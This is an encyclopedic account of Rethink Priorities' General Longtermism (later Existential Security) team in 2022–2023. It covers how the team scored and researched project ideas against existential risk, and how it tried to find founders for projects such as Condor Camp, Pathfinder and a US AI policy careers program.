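# Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team and its attempt to incubate projects against existential risk, 2022–2023

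## What the team was set up to do, and who led it

The General Longtermism team was a small unit of Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organization. It spent 2022 and 2023 looking for new projects that might reduce existential risk and trying to get them started. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Linch Zhang led the team in 2022 and Ben Snodin led it in 2023. In the spring of 2023, its members renamed it the Existential Security team, or XST. Almost all public information about the team comes from posts by its members or their employer, often written with funders and future colleagues in mind.

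Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Some philosophers hold a stronger version. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* describes longtermism as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways of doing good are to influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead. Existential risk matters a great deal on either version, because extinction would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones. Most of the team's money, staff and ideas came from effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

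Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis started Rethink Priorities in 2018 as a six-month experiment, with $12,500 of their own money. In its early years the organization worked mainly on animal welfare, and it hoped to do good by improving the decisions of grantmakers and charities. By November 2021 it had 28 staff and expected to spend about $2.1 million that year, as Rethink Priorities (2021) reported in its plans for 2022. It planned to expand its longtermist team and to help with what effective altruists then called the "funding overhang", which meant that donors had more money for the movement than it had good projects to spend it on. Rethink Priorities wanted to find work that could use a lot of money and still meet a high standard of cost-effectiveness.

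More research alone would not close that gap. In *Rethink Priorities' 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (2022), the organization explained that some of the most promising areas lacked projects able to take the money, and that it believed it had the knowledge, operations staff and fundraising ability to start some. So it gave a new team a remit that went beyond research. Abraham Rowe (2022) advertised for staff that March in *Rethink Priorities' Operations team is expanding*, where he described "new programs beyond research", including an initiative to incubate large longtermist projects, with work on one to three of them to begin soon. Incubation here means choosing a project idea, finding founders for it and supporting them until the project stands alone. Rethink Priorities remained mainly a research organization, though its animal welfare department was also incubating an organization,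 to tackle problems with the use of insects as food and feed. By Snodin's later account, the longtermist team was distinguished by being much more open than other teams to producing things other than research.

### The theory of change

At the end of 2022, Zhang wrote Rethink Priorities' review of the year, which described the team's plan and how closely the team had followed it. The main aim was to help people create "longtermist megaprojects" faster and better. The team used this term for projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk at scale while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, Rethink Priorities spent about $7.5 million in 2022.

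The team planned to imagine projects or other goals that the world might want to have achieved in 5 to 20 years, rank them, and research the best ones. It would then work backwards from each to something people could do now: make a grant, do further research or, above all, incubate a small organization that might grow into a large one. The team would also look for people who could do well in longtermist research, policy or grantmaking, and help them test their fit for such work and gain the experience they would need.

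One example of the method is Zhang's work on civilizational shelters, which are refuges meant to let some people survive certain global catastrophes. He began by writing private scoping documents, looking for someone to lead a project, and recommending grants to two people who wanted to explore the field.

For most ideas, the team planned to choose the project first and find a founder afterwards. It would pick ideas that looked good assuming an ideal founder existed, narrow them to 5 to 10 by studying their feasibility, then try to recruit founders and keep the best pairings. It put less effort into starting from a list of strong founders or helping organizations that other people had already created. The Special Projects team, a separate unit that Zhang had urged Rethink Priorities to set up, became responsible for operational help. It also offers fiscal sponsorship, in which an established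 charity gives a project its legal and financial home for a fee.

The team's secondary aim was strategic clarity research, meaning work on which intermediate goals people should pursue to improve the long-term future.

Zhang acknowledged that neither aim described the year very well. He wrote that the team had worked mainly on "somewhat scalable" entrepreneurial projects, and otherwise on whatever projects and research questions looked especially valuable at the time. Snodin, for instance, began by finishing a study of the risks from advanced nanotechnology.

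The team was small for what it was trying to do. Zhang was its only member in January 2022. Snodin, Renan Araujo and Max Räuker joined in February, though Räuker left in May for AI governance research. Marie Buhl joined in August, and three temporary fellows, Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien, followed in September. From January to the end of November, the team worked 54.5 full-time-equivalent months, an average of about five full-time people. This cost about $721,000, or about $159,000 per full-time person-year. Of the total, $542,000 was direct spending, mostly payroll, and $179,000 was the team's share of operations.

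Snodin, in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* (2023), called the team members who remained in 2023 "generalist and relatively junior", with one to five years' experience of work related to existential risk. Araujo had trained in law and criminal justice policy, and Kraprayoon had worked on public sector reform. But the team reported to Wildeford, who was an experienced founder.

### The retreat from megaprojects

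Creating megaprojects required a donor who could pay for them, and in early 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, could do so. In November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote that it had set up the team "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund". Zhang's review of the year does not describe the team as built around the fund, though he was one of its regranters, outsiders who recommended grants on its behalf.

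FTX collapsed in November 2022. In response, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of effective altruism, opened a program for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse, according to its *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Technology stocks, another source of the movement's wealth, had already fallen a long way that year. Zhang guessed that the two events together had cut effective altruist funds to about a quarter of their January level, though he said he had not worked this out rigorously.

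The team had enough money from other sources to pay its own salaries until the end of 2023, but it had lost the most likely funder of the projects it was trying to incubate. Zhang judged that the appetite for megaprojects had "gone down immensely". He had also come to think that building shelters in full fell below the bar for longtermist funding, partly because there was less money and partly because he expected advanced AI to arrive relatively soon.

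But the team had been moving towards smaller projects before the crash. Zhang gave several reasons: small projects that looked cost-effective were much easier to find than large ones, some members preferred them, and the word "megaproject" had drawn criticism. Rethink Priorities reported that the most promising ideas needed millions of dollars, not hundreds of millions. The team's earlier work supports these explanations, though they all date from after the crash, when it was convenient to think that the team had been leaving megaprojects anyway. Two small projects were under way well before November. Araujo had cofounded Condor Camp, which introduced talented Brazilian students to longtermism, and Snodin had cofounded Pathfinder, a career service for mid-career professionals.

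### A new strategy, revised within weeks

With the original aim gone, the team spent about three months deciding what to do instead. Zhang described two leading options that winter. The team could continue with entrepreneurial longtermism, which means starting new organizations, programs or services for longtermist reasons, rather than writing research. Or it could merge into Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team and study how to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

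The team chose entrepreneurship, which by Snodin's account was consistently every member's first choice. He gave the reasons in *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy for 2023*, published in May. The work could have a large impact, and few people in effective altruism were doing it. Rethink Priorities had a strong operations team, which new projects would need. Colleagues were already working on AI governance, so a team that launched projects would make the organization's longtermist work more varied.

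Hardly anyone on the team had launched much before, and its members knew it. Early in 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) invited expressions of interest from people who might lead a "Longtermist Incubator" for a trial of 6 to 12 months. It wanted people with at least two years' experience of running an incubator, founding a company or leading projects that could grow, and it expected a shortage of such people to be a key bottleneck. By May the plan relied on four existing team members, Snodin, Araujo, Buhl and Kraprayoon. Snodin wrote that, given their lack of experience, much would depend on the quality of the outside advice they could get.

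The strategy covered April to October 2023 and divided the team's time three ways.

| Work | Share of time | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist entrepreneurship | 65% | Researching project ideas, finding founders and supporting them |
| Strategic clarity research | 25% | High-level questions, at first about how the effective altruism movement should grow |
| Flexible time | 10% | Projects that members cared about, and urgent opportunities |

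The team's targets were more modest than the previous year's. It aimed to write five detailed project memos by the end of June, and to finish one piece of strategic research and launch one promising new project by the end of October. In an earlier Rethink Priorities call for ideas, *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented*, a team member had mentioned incubating two or three projects in 2023. Snodin said the team had been "maximally ambitious" and keen to grow in 2022, but now expected to grow more slowly.

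The team changed its name from "General Longtermism" to "Existential Security" when it adopted the new plan. Snodin thought the new name was slightly more descriptive and closer to what the team worked on.

On 12 June, five weeks after publishing the strategy, Snodin announced changes to it following a team retreat. The four members working on it would now focus only on incubation. They dropped the flexible time and the strategic research due to start in the second half of the year, because the incubation plan was very ambitious for such a small group. For the rest of 2023, they would help launch only projects related to AI, because most of the best ideas they had found so far concerned AI and a narrower field would let them build deeper expertise and better contacts. Snodin also thought that some AI projects had become easier to carry out, which he later attributed to growing public awareness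 of the risk.

The team had begun drafting the strategy in February and acting on it in March, so by June it had two or three months of experience, which helps explain the speed of the change. Choosing AI weakened one argument for launching projects, which was that it would set the team apart from colleagues who already worked on AI. Both teams now worked on AI and differed only in method. According to *Existential Security Incubation*, Rethink Priorities' page introducing the team to possible founders, the team was particularly interested in US policy and the governance of AI laboratories.

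### Zhang and Snodin

Zhang had joined Rethink Priorities in October 2020. Before that, he programmed for Google and the food company Impossible Foods, worked on forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic, and led several local effective altruism groups. While he ran the team, he was also a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes longtermist grants.

When a reader of the 2023 strategy asked why he had gone back to research, Linch Zhang replied that he had never really wanted to be a manager. He had taken the job because he thought effective altruism was short of managers and the new team could do important work. He still believed both things, but he didn't think he was an unusually good fit for management, and it had not made him happy. He also had less time for it than he would have liked, and the team concluded that he would achieve more on projects with lighter and less regular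 demands. He stayed at Rethink Priorities as a senior researcher with his own agenda in strategic research, which the June changes did not affect. He has since become a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought. According to Forethought's page on him, he is also a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and writes a newsletter, *The Linchpin*.

Snodin earned a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology at Oxford and spent five years as a quantitative analyst, according to his profile from his time as team lead. He was then a senior research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied existential risk and the long-term future, where he began the nanotechnology research he finished at Rethink Priorities. He co-led Pathfinder from April to September 2022, so he had a few months' first-hand experience of starting a project by the time he took over the team.

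He still led the team when it turned away from incubation in December 2023. Since then he has changed his name to Benedict Bruckamp and moved into testing AI systems. He was a project manager at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and then a contractor for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, where he worked on its benchmark of how long a task the models can complete. According to his current profile, he is now a research scientist at SaferAI and leads its work on model evaluations. SaferAI is a France-based nonprofit that works on AI risk management, according to the OECD's page on its managing director, Henry Papadatos.

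## How project ideas were collected, scored and tested

Because the team chose projects before founders, it had to compare many ideas in fields that most of the team knew only slightly. During 2022 its members collected a few hundred ideas from existing lists, interviews with experts and each other (Rethink Priorities, 2022). They then removed duplicates and ideas that were vague, plainly low in impact or hard to expand, which left slightly more than 100.

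Zhang started building a model to rank these ideas, Räuker and Araujo continued it, and Araujo and Buhl finished it. Zhang found the job hard to do well and called the process "pretty iterative and messy", so the orderly sequence of steps was partly imposed afterwards.

### The weighted factor model

In a weighted factor model, scorers rate each idea on several criteria, multiply each rating by a fixed weight and add up the results. Rethink Priorities listed five criteria: how much the project might reduce existential risk, its cost, its feasibility, its downside risk, and any advantage Rethink Priorities would have in working on it. The team kept the scores private.

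The ideas and numbers in the following example are invented. Ratings run from 0 to 10, and a high rating is always good, so a cheap project gets a high rating for cost.

| Criterion | Weight | Refuge for 1,000 people | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in existential risk | 40% | 9 | 5 |
| Tractability | 20% | 3 | 8 |
| Low cost | 15% | 2 | 8 |
| Low downside risk | 15% | 7 | 6 |
| Team's own advantage | 10% | 3 | 7 |
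| Weighted total | | 5.85 | 6.40 |

The training course scores higher, although the refuge would reduce risk far more if it worked. If the scorers raised the weight on risk reduction to 60% and shrank the other weights in proportion, the refuge would score higher, by 6.9 to 5.9. Adding up the ratings also lets good ratings make up for a very low one, even though a project that nobody can carry out is worth nothing.

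Buhl and Araujo did most of the scoring, quickly and with some help from colleagues. The team then grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers disagreed. An idea that one scorer ranks 5th and another ranks 45th has the same average as one they rank 24th and 26th, but a few hours of research could change the team's view of the first idea much more. The team picked ideas for further study if they scored well, divided the scorers or looked interesting.

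### Speedruns

Further study usually began with a speedrun, the team's name for an investigation of one idea lasting about 10 to 15 hours. The researcher worked out what the project would involve, then briefly assessed its cost-effectiveness, the harm it might do and whether the field had room for another project. According to Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, the introduction to the published series, the team preferred a rough idea of several projects to a good understanding of a few. The team assigned speedruns to fellows and research assistants in their first couple of months, partly so that they could practice research. None of them were experts in the subjects they studied.

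The team planned at least 20 speedruns, finished 13 before FTX's collapse made it stop and reassess, and published three. It released the topics of the others after a reader of Zhang's review pointed out that the public might otherwise never hear about the unpromising ideas.

The team held back the rest for several reasons. Speedruns on an AI auditing organization and an AI whistleblowing organization concerned work it wanted to keep confidential. One on support for independent researchers had grown into a larger project, and one on coordinating the biosecurity community was useful mainly inside Rethink Priorities. The team judged that several others, including those on an AI ethics organization and manuals for restarting civilization, would take too much time to publish. These drafts were unusually rough, contained dangerous information or made claims that readers could easily misunderstand.

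The team published three speedruns, leaving out any that had led to longer research, and it did not choose them for how promising the ideas seemed. Outsiders can therefore check its reasoning only on ideas it did not pursue further at the time.

### Feeding people in a nuclear winter

One of the three, which Rethink Priorities published in Buhl's first-person account, concerned food after a nuclear war. Smoke from a large war could block sunlight and cool the planet, causing a nuclear winter that would sharply reduce harvests. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organization, had identified foods that might fill the gap, such as seaweed, leaf protein and greenhouse crops. Buhl considered a series of increasingly large pilots to test how fast producers could increase output of these foods. She reasoned that successful pilots could persuade governments to prepare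 plans, which would make a famine shorter and milder. This would reduce conflict and therefore the chance that civilization would collapse.

Buhl spent about 10 hours on the study, then another 5 to 10 after ALLFED staff commented on it. Her estimate of cost-effectiveness used these inputs:

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of the pilots | $10–100 million |
| Chance of a major nuclear war this century | 5–26% |
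| Chance that such a war causes a nuclear winter | about 11% |
| Existential risk from nuclear war this century | about 0.18% |
| Chance that the pilots lead to strong food plans | 15–60% |
| Share of the risk that such plans would remove | 5–30% |

The upper figure for war, which Buhl thought was probably much too high, came from extending an annual chance of 0.38% over 78 years. She compared the 0.18% with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 0.1%. She based the last two inputs on her own intuition.

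The model put the cost of removing one basis point of existential risk, which is 0.01 percentage points, at about $260 million. The 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The team had a median bar of $500 million per basis point and a stricter one of $100 million, so the idea passed one and failed the other. (The fall in funding soon made both bars out of date.)

The following check of the arithmetic is not part of the speedrun. The midpoints of the ranges are a cost of $55 million, a 37.5% chance that the pilots lead to strong plans, and a 17.5% cut in the risk if they do. Multiplying 0.18% by 37.5% and 17.5% gives about 0.012%, or 1.2 basis points, at roughly $50 million per basis point. The published median is about five times higher, so the stated inputs alone do not reproduce it. Part of the gap may come from the wide ranges behind the 0.18%. Using geometric midpoints for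 all the ranges, including those, gives about $150 million per basis point.

Buhl calculated the published median in Guesstimate, a tool that draws random values from each input's range and recalculates the answer. The answer changed whenever she refreshed the page, and it was sometimes negative. She ignored the negative answers, refreshed the page 11 times and took the median of the results. She warned that the 70% interval was not technically a 70% interval, because she had not entered all the inputs as 70% intervals.

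ALLFED's estimates were about 100 times more optimistic. Most of the gap seems to come from a disagreement about the size of the danger. Buhl put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would lead to an existential catastrophe at 0.12% to 2%, while ALLFED's most recent paper, which surveyed researchers, put it at 1% to 90%. ALLFED also counted the risk from smaller food shortages of around 10%, a risk Buhl had assumed was trivial.

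Buhl gave her model little weight. She thought someone should probably run the pilots, mainly because they could help in several ways and seemed unlikely to do much harm. A commenter who had analyzed 145 countries disagreed about the harm, arguing that for 59 of them, protecting that country's food supply alone would be harmful in expectation. The commenter reasoned that this would increase the global influence of countries with poor social and economic indicators, and assumed, with significant uncertainty, that such an increase would be bad.

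Even so, Buhl advised against incubating a project. ALLFED was already planning pilots, and a team at Penn State University had about $3 million from Open Philanthropy to work on emergency food. She saw only about a 10% chance that the idea belonged in the top 10 on the team's list.

### Protective equipment and AI prizes

The numbers looked far better in Buhl's other published speedrun, on better protective equipment for pandemics. Buhl (2023), in *Speedrun*, estimated that developing a cheap, easy-to-use protective suit would cost $27 million per basis point, which cleared even the stricter bar. She still recommended leaving the work to groups with more biosecurity expertise because of the same objection.

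Wildeford, two levels above Buhl at Rethink Priorities, commented that the model had statistical faults. It applied the project's 50% chance of failure by halving every result instead of setting half the results to zero. It also allowed negative probabilities, and it probably overstated the risk of a pandemic by averaging estimates that differed by several orders of magnitude. Wildeford's corrected version gave a 50% chance that the money would achieve nothing and, if the project did work, a 70% interval of about $26 million to $12.9 billion per basis point. Buhl's median was close to the optimistic end of that interval. Another reader, using different distributions, got $12 million per basis point in expectation.

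Wildeford said the model had not mattered to the decision, and the speedruns support this. Both of Buhl's ideas met the ordinary bar, but she rejected both because others were better placed to pursue them. The useful part of the work was finding out who was already active in the field.

In the third speedrun that Rethink Priorities published, O'Brien spent about 16 hours considering a very large prize for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He compared it with the Millennium Prizes for solving famous mathematical problems, which he estimated had attracted 7 million hours of research. An alignment prize that attracted one-fortieth as much research, or 175,000 hours, would cost about $5,700 an hour if it were worth $1 billion and $570 an hour if it were worth $100 million. O'Brien was mildly in favor, provided the organizers ran it especially well,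 but he later doubted the comparison because the Millennium Prizes have a prestige among academics that a new prize would lack.

### The 2023 list of 20 projects

The team started again with a new list in spring 2023. Buhl asked the public for ideas that March, and suggestions from readers of the Rethink Priorities post included an engineering laboratory for prototypes and a television contest in which teams would try to rebuild technology from a manual. About 80% of the ideas came from outside the team.

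Three researchers reduced about 300 ideas to a shortlist, according to Rethink Priorities. They scored the ideas with a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each. One or two trusted experts in each field then commented on the leading ideas. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, and another checked the reasoning. The process took about 100 hours. In June the team published 20 of the ideas. It left out some that it considered most promising, because they were confidential, sensitive or especially risky.

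The Rethink Priorities list named five tentative favorites:

- **Security at leading AI laboratories.** The project would steer top information security and cybersecurity specialists towards the laboratories, to make it harder to steal powerful models.
- **Coordination among AI laboratories.** It would bring companies together to agree on safety standards, so that competition put less pressure on them to rush.
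- **Field building for AI policy.** The team wanted more people with a good understanding of AI risk in government, above all in the United States. It suggested programs for undergraduates and for conservatives.
- **Moving researchers into AI safety.** The project would help people who work on making AI more powerful to switch to making it safer.
- **Markets for biodefense technology.** It would look for regular buyers for products such as far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to disrupt the spread of airborne germs.

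Seven of the other 15 projects also concerned AI, including alignment prizes and a database of AI incidents. Four concerned biological risks, including a watchdog for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and one was a unit to plan for crises in either field. The remaining three were meant to improve research and grantmaking within effective altruism. One of these, support for independent researchers, had been the subject of a speedrun the year before.

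The team estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea on its list of 20 after another 5 to 10 hours of study, roughly the rate at which it had dropped ideas in 2022. It recommended the list only as a starting point and discouraged all but a few well-placed people from trying the most sensitive projects, such as coordination among laboratories.

### Objections and replies

When a reader asked whether cost-effectiveness had been a key factor, the team replied that it had, but only through separate scores for impact and cost. Scorers judged impact by assuming a project would be executed very successfully, at about the 90th percentile, because the team expected most of the benefit to come from a few outstanding successes. The cost score usually relied on a rough proxy, and the impact score was "basically just a guess". This method favors ideas that would do very well if executed very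 well, and it left the difficulty of finding people who could execute them that well for later.

The same reader asked whether the team knew why nobody had already carried out each idea. The team had not considered the question explicitly and admitted that it could easily be missing important reasons. Another reader argued that the laboratories' own governance teams were better placed to coordinate with each other, and pointed out that companies had just set up the Frontier Model Forum to do so. The team agreed that the idea was now less promising than when it published the list.

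The team kept its scores private because the inputs were extremely uncertain and people might take a ranking from a fairly respected organization too seriously, even with warnings. This worry is reasonable, but keeping the scores private also meant that nobody outside the team could test how much the ranking depended on the weights.

When a reader remarked on how much of the list concerned AI, the team said this was mainly because its contacts knew more about AI. About 40% of the original 300 ideas concerned AI, 25% building up the movement, 15% biological risks and 20% everything else. But AI's share rose to 55% of the published projects (11 of 20), so the contacts' knowledge does not fully explain the emphasis on AI. The researchers also assumed that AI accounted for a large majority of existential risk, and the team advised anyone who disagreed to expect a different list.

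### Charity Entrepreneurship's longer evaluations

Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for charities and trains founders to start them, spends far longer on selection. The organization's *CE* (2023) describes a typical round as a six-month process in which researchers start with 200 to 400 ideas and study the remaining ones in more depth at each stage. In 2022, Charity Entrepreneurship applied this method to health security, including pandemics. Its researchers consulted experts at several stages, looked at case studies and forecasts, and modeled how many lives each leading idea might save over 50 years. They wrote full reports on the best ideas and recommended two: campaigning for new ways to pay for antibiotics, and campaigning for academic guidelines to limit research that others could misuse.

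Charity Entrepreneurship published scores for its long list and some of its cost-effectiveness models, so readers could challenge individual numbers. One reader asked why it expected advocacy to raise a US antibiotics bill's chance of passing so much. A staff member cited case studies of other campaigns but conceded that the estimated rise of 7.5 percentage points was guesswork. The estimate was still a guess after six months of research, but publishing it meant that people who knew more about American lobbying could correct it.

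The method would have been harder to apply to the team's ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship's staff tend to distrust risk estimates based on speculation about future technology, and they want charities to produce measurable results along the way. Few projects against AI risk would meet that standard. On protective equipment, where the two organizations' interests overlapped, Charity Entrepreneurship's longer process led it to much the same conclusion as Buhl had reached in 15 hours. It was very excited about research into tests and protective equipment but unsure that it was the right organization to get such a project started.

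BlueDot, which has since run its own experiments in starting projects, studied a single idea in more depth. Before recruiting any founders, its staff spent three weeks researching stockpiles of protective equipment and interviewed more than 50 experts. Buhl had suspected that stockpiling and demand might be bigger obstacles than developing the equipment, but she didn't have time to find out during a speedrun.

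### Snodin's doubts about the method

By December 2023, Snodin no longer thought the weighted factor model had been the best choice, though he held this view, like most of his reflections on the year, with low confidence. At least once, the team believed it had thoroughly investigated an apparent gap, then found that many other people had projects in the area. He came to expect such areas to be less neglected than they first appeared.

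Snodin suggested that the team could have concentrated on talking to the central people working on AI risk until it really understood their views. Or it could have built deep knowledge and contacts in one field, such as US AI policy, before considering particular projects. In 2023 the experts had mostly commented on ideas that the team had already scored, and Snodin now wanted their knowledge to shape the search from the start.

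## How founders were sought and projects supported

In 2022 the team mainly took a project-first approach, choosing an idea that had done well in its rankings and then recruiting a founder to carry it out. Rethink Priorities described two other approaches in Zhang's review of the year.

On the founder-first route, the team would look for a promising project to suit each strong founder it already knew, then compare these pairings with the project-first ones. On the other route, Rethink Priorities would give operational support to an existing organization. Zhang called this "incubation", although it didn't involve choosing an idea or finding a founder.

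In the 2023 strategy, Snodin gave the case for the founder-first route, which means accepting ideas that look weaker in the abstract because the founder suits them unusually well. He thought this match might matter as much as the choice of project, because even an excellent idea can achieve nothing, or do harm, if the founder executes it badly.

### The Special Projects team

The Special Projects team, which started work in July 2022, provided operational support, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a summary of the organization's 2023 tax filing. Rethink Priorities had grown from 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years. When it announced the new team, it said other projects could use this experience of hiring and administration.

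The team handled two kinds of project. Rethink Priorities' own staff started the "incubated" ones, which would either close or become independent when incubation ended. Outsiders ran the "fiscally sponsored" ones and kept control of their decisions, while Rethink Priorities oversaw their finances for a fee. Both kinds could get help with budgets, accounts, contracts, websites and hiring. Zhang's researchers helped decide which outside projects to sponsor.

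By late 2023 the Special Projects team had the equivalent of five full-time staff. In a call for new projects to sponsor, Rethink Priorities (2023) offered to coordinate and review grant applications, but not to write them or speak to funders on a project's behalf. Sponsored projects could therefore hand over most of their paperwork but still had to raise their own money.

### Two projects founded by staff

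Condor Camp grew out of research by Araujo, who then ran it himself, so the team did not have to look for a founder. The pilot brought 13 Brazilian university students to Cusco, Peru, in the summer of 2022 for seminars on subjects including AI safety, pandemics and global poverty. Zhang described it as a 10-day workshop, though the dates he gave cover only six days. Participants later founded the first effective altruism group at a Brazilian university, in São Paulo, and the country's first university group on AI safety. Zhang credited the camp with these results but did not explain how the team knew that the students would not have founded the groups without it.

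After the pilot and a year of experiments, Carmen Medina replaced Araujo as director. In a testimonial on Rethink Priorities' incubation page, Medina credited the incubation program with the camp's "conception, creation, and growth". Rethink Priorities was still sponsoring the camp in November 2023 and described it as an annual event. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* (2024) does not name the camp among the projects that received support that year, but its list was not exhaustive, so the omission does not show that the camp had closed.

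Snodin founded Pathfinder with Claire Boine but later stepped back for personal reasons. The service offered professionals with at least five years' experience up to five sessions of career advice, coaching on problems such as imposter syndrome, mentoring for people who wanted to prove themselves in a new field, and introductions to employers. By late 2022 Pathfinder had served or was serving 110 people, and it hoped to reach another 166 in 2023. These figures don't show how many people changed careers.

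Pathfinder later became Successif. Rethink Priorities did not include it among the projects it sponsored in 2023, which suggests that Successif had become independent by then.

### The search for outside founders

Finding someone outside the team was harder. In April 2022, Räuker studied how people enter AI safety work and came up with two ideas for recruiting more people into the field, both of which seemed suitable for a pilot. By the end of the year he had left the team and nobody was championing either idea. Zhang was still fairly excited about projects of this kind, though, and offered to share the private drafts.

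Kraprayoon's research on cleaning indoor air did not need a founder, because he could work with an existing organization, the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Together they released a report on indoor air and biological risks, with recommendations for funders, and submitted a public comment to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Zhang looked for someone to lead a complete civilizational shelter project. He recommended grants for an architect in training, who helped organize a meeting called SHELTER Weekend, and an engineer, who was exploring whether he was suited to the work. But Zhang did not find a team that he considered an excellent fit for the whole project. He suggested that too few people in effective altruism might have the right experience, that he might not have given the search enough time or priority, or that he might be overestimating the project's difficulty. He rated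 his efforts to get cheaper resilience projects started as "mediocre-to-poor" and expected to do little more in the field.

The best result came from a forum post in March 2022, in which Zhang proposed an early-warning forecasting center, a small agency that would watch for pivotal events and alert people in time to respond. A reader called Alex D replied with enthusiasm. He had experience in epidemic and cyber threat intelligence, forecasting and management, and Zhang thought him in many ways the ideal founder. The two met weekly for several months. By the end of the year they had tentatively named the project Farpoint, planned for Alex D to lead it with Zhang as an occasional adviser, and were looking for funding.

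Zhang tentatively counted Farpoint as a success for founder search, but warned that the project was at a very early stage and that the method might not work again. Rethink Priorities did not name Farpoint in the track record on its 2023 incubation page or among the projects it sponsored that year. Zhang also tried to build a general system for matching founders with projects, but he said nothing very interesting came of it.

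### The three stages of 2023

In 2023 the team organized incubation as a sequence of project research, founder search and founder support. Snodin gave the numbers for each stage that December:

| Stage | Started with | Ended with |
|---|---|---|
| Project research | About 300 ideas, of which the team seriously considered 19 | 4 ideas worth a founder search |
| Founder search | 4 ideas | 1 founding team |
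| Founder support | 1 founding team | A pilot due to begin in January 2024 |

Project research was meant to produce a memo on each leading idea. The researcher looked for fatal obstacles and serious risks of harm, then wrote a plan detailed enough for a founder to start from. In practice this research overlapped with the founder search, because the early part of the search often led the team to investigate the project further.

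The team thought that research was its strength and that it would need advice and partners for the other two stages. Support for founders could include finding them a cofounder, advising them on fundraising and strategy, and lending them a research assistant. From August to December, about one full-time member of the Special Projects team helped find and support founders for a single project. Only one of the four ideas got a founding team, but it was also the only one for which the team carried out a full, formal search.

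### Plans for finding founders

Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised early in the year for an incubator lead, with a full-time salary of $67,000 to $115,000, but it had not committed to hiring anyone, and the team ran the program itself. The incubation page listed Jacintha Baas, an entrepreneur with more than 10 years' experience founding and expanding organizations, as an adviser. Snodin later found that money for experienced contractors or new staff was hard to get.

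The team first sought founders through Mike McCormick, who had assembled a group of entrepreneurs and executives interested in longtermist projects. According to the strategy Rethink Priorities published in May, a key bottleneck for McCormick's group was a lack of detailed project ideas, which the team believed it could supply. McCormick tentatively planned a meeting for the third quarter of 2023, and the team set its June deadline for project memos with that meeting in mind. Even if nobody adopted an idea, the team expected to meet possible advisers and future cofounders.

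Snodin did not mention the meeting in his December account, so it is unclear whether it took place. By then he thought entrepreneurs with little previous contact with effective altruism were much less suited to the team's AI projects than he had first expected. He listed outreach to traditional entrepreneurs among the approaches the team had not tried.

The team also planned to employ one or two founders in residence. Each would study a field on a 3- to 12-month contract with Rethink Priorities, then start a project of their choosing. Snodin expected a steady salary to attract people who could not otherwise afford the risk. The founders would also learn the field thoroughly, feel that the project was theirs, and might be able to advise the team on its other work.

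But a salary and time to explore might also attract good researchers who were poor entrepreneurs. Rethink Priorities would have to pay them before any project existed, and trust them to use its name while they pursued their own ideas. It could not vet them perfectly, and a bad hire might harm the organization's culture. Lower pay or a shorter contract would reduce these risks, but also the security that was the main attraction for founders.

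In an application on the funding platform Manifund (2023), the team asked for money to test the founder-in-residence idea with one person for 12 months. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, liked the team's general approach but doubted this part of it. He knew of no breakout technology company that had started with a founder in residence. He also said that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had once admitted founders without ideas, apparently with poor results. But he added that Charity Entrepreneurship seemed to do well by choosing people first and then giving them ideas.

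Snodin replied that longtermist projects might differ from companies, without saying which differences mattered, and that the team would learn more from a trial than from further theorizing. Chen's example of Charity Entrepreneurship also supported the proposal only weakly, because that organization gives founders ideas it has already researched, whereas a founder in residence would have to find one. When Chen asked for examples of people the team would like to hire, Snodin had no names he felt free to share, though he said at least one promising person had expressed interest.

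The team never ran the trial. Snodin wrote in December that money for structured programs of this kind was very hard to get. The team also had not made a concerted effort to find outstanding founders and design projects around them, although the May plan included a brief search of that kind. Several promising founders who were well connected in the field had asked for help unprompted, but the team could offer them little, and Snodin admitted that it had not tried very hard.

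### The AI advocacy project

One of the two main results of 2023 was an AI advocacy project that the team itself ran, without outside founders. The idea came from the team's research, and work began in June. By December, team members had put about 0.4 full-time-equivalent years into it. Snodin wrote that the work had a positive effect on AI advocacy efforts, but he did not name the project or describe the effect, so outsiders cannot check the claim or trace what happened to the project.

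### The US policy careers project

The other result came from the team's one full founder search. Snodin did not name the project but said it would prepare talented university students for careers in US policy so that they could work on extreme risks from AI. The description matches a founder role that Rethink Priorities (2023) had advertised that autumn, with a deadline of 25 September, for a project on "field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US".

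The advertisement said that a clear career path had emerged for research on AI safety, but that fewer people had worked on building one for policy jobs in Washington. Rethink Priorities wanted one full-time founder or two part-time ones, and offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work. They would begin with a cheap pilot, such as a policy competition on a campus. Rethink Priorities promised seed money, research help and operational support. An advisory committee would oversee the project until it became independent, and the founders would be responsible for raising further money.

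Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, according to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*. Joseph had founded a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena, who has a doctorate in law, had worked on climate and nuclear law and for a legal software startup. They had not worked together before, which the grant proposal listed as a risk.

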